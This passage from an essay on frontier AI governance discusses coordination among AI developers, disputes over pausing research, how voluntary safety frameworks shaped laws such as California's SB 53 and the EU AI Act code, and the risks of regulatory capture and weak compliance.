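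Both companies were now asking for a rule that would bind everyone, as the payoff table would suggest, since each gains 4 if both delay. Such a rule is much harder to arrange than a first move. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* described how Altman had taken staff through three proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get all the leading developers to agree.

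Some critics think an agreement among American companies wouldn't be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland proposes leading by sacrifice, with a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. They disagree about whether China would follow, and evidence of how American companies react to one another can't settle that.

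### When the follower is a legislature

The largest effect of going first may be on regulation, because a law also reaches developers that would not have followed an example. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all deal with how leading developers assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic credits the voluntary frameworks with helping to shape these rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from a research centre with no obvious reason to favour the company, also describes the frameworks as a foundation for them.

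Regulation also makes later imitation harder to detect. In 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules. A researcher who counted it as another company following Anthropic's lead would mistake legal compliance for imitation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves practices that go beyond what the law requires to OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework.

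A leader that helps to write the rules can also be accused of regulatory capture, which means using regulation to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic already has the staff and procedures that such laws require, while a newcomer would have to build them, although Anthropic's policy does recommend sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A leader that asks for a law out of self-interest can still increase the public good, because everyone is safer if the law makes a careless rival introduce real safeguards.

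A more serious weakness is that a company can comply with a law while doing much less than the leader, if the law requires it to publish a framework but lets it choose the thresholds and judge its own tests. Independent auditors with access to the models could narrow that gap. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers in some circumstances, but the company's models didn't yet meet those conditions when it adopted the policy.
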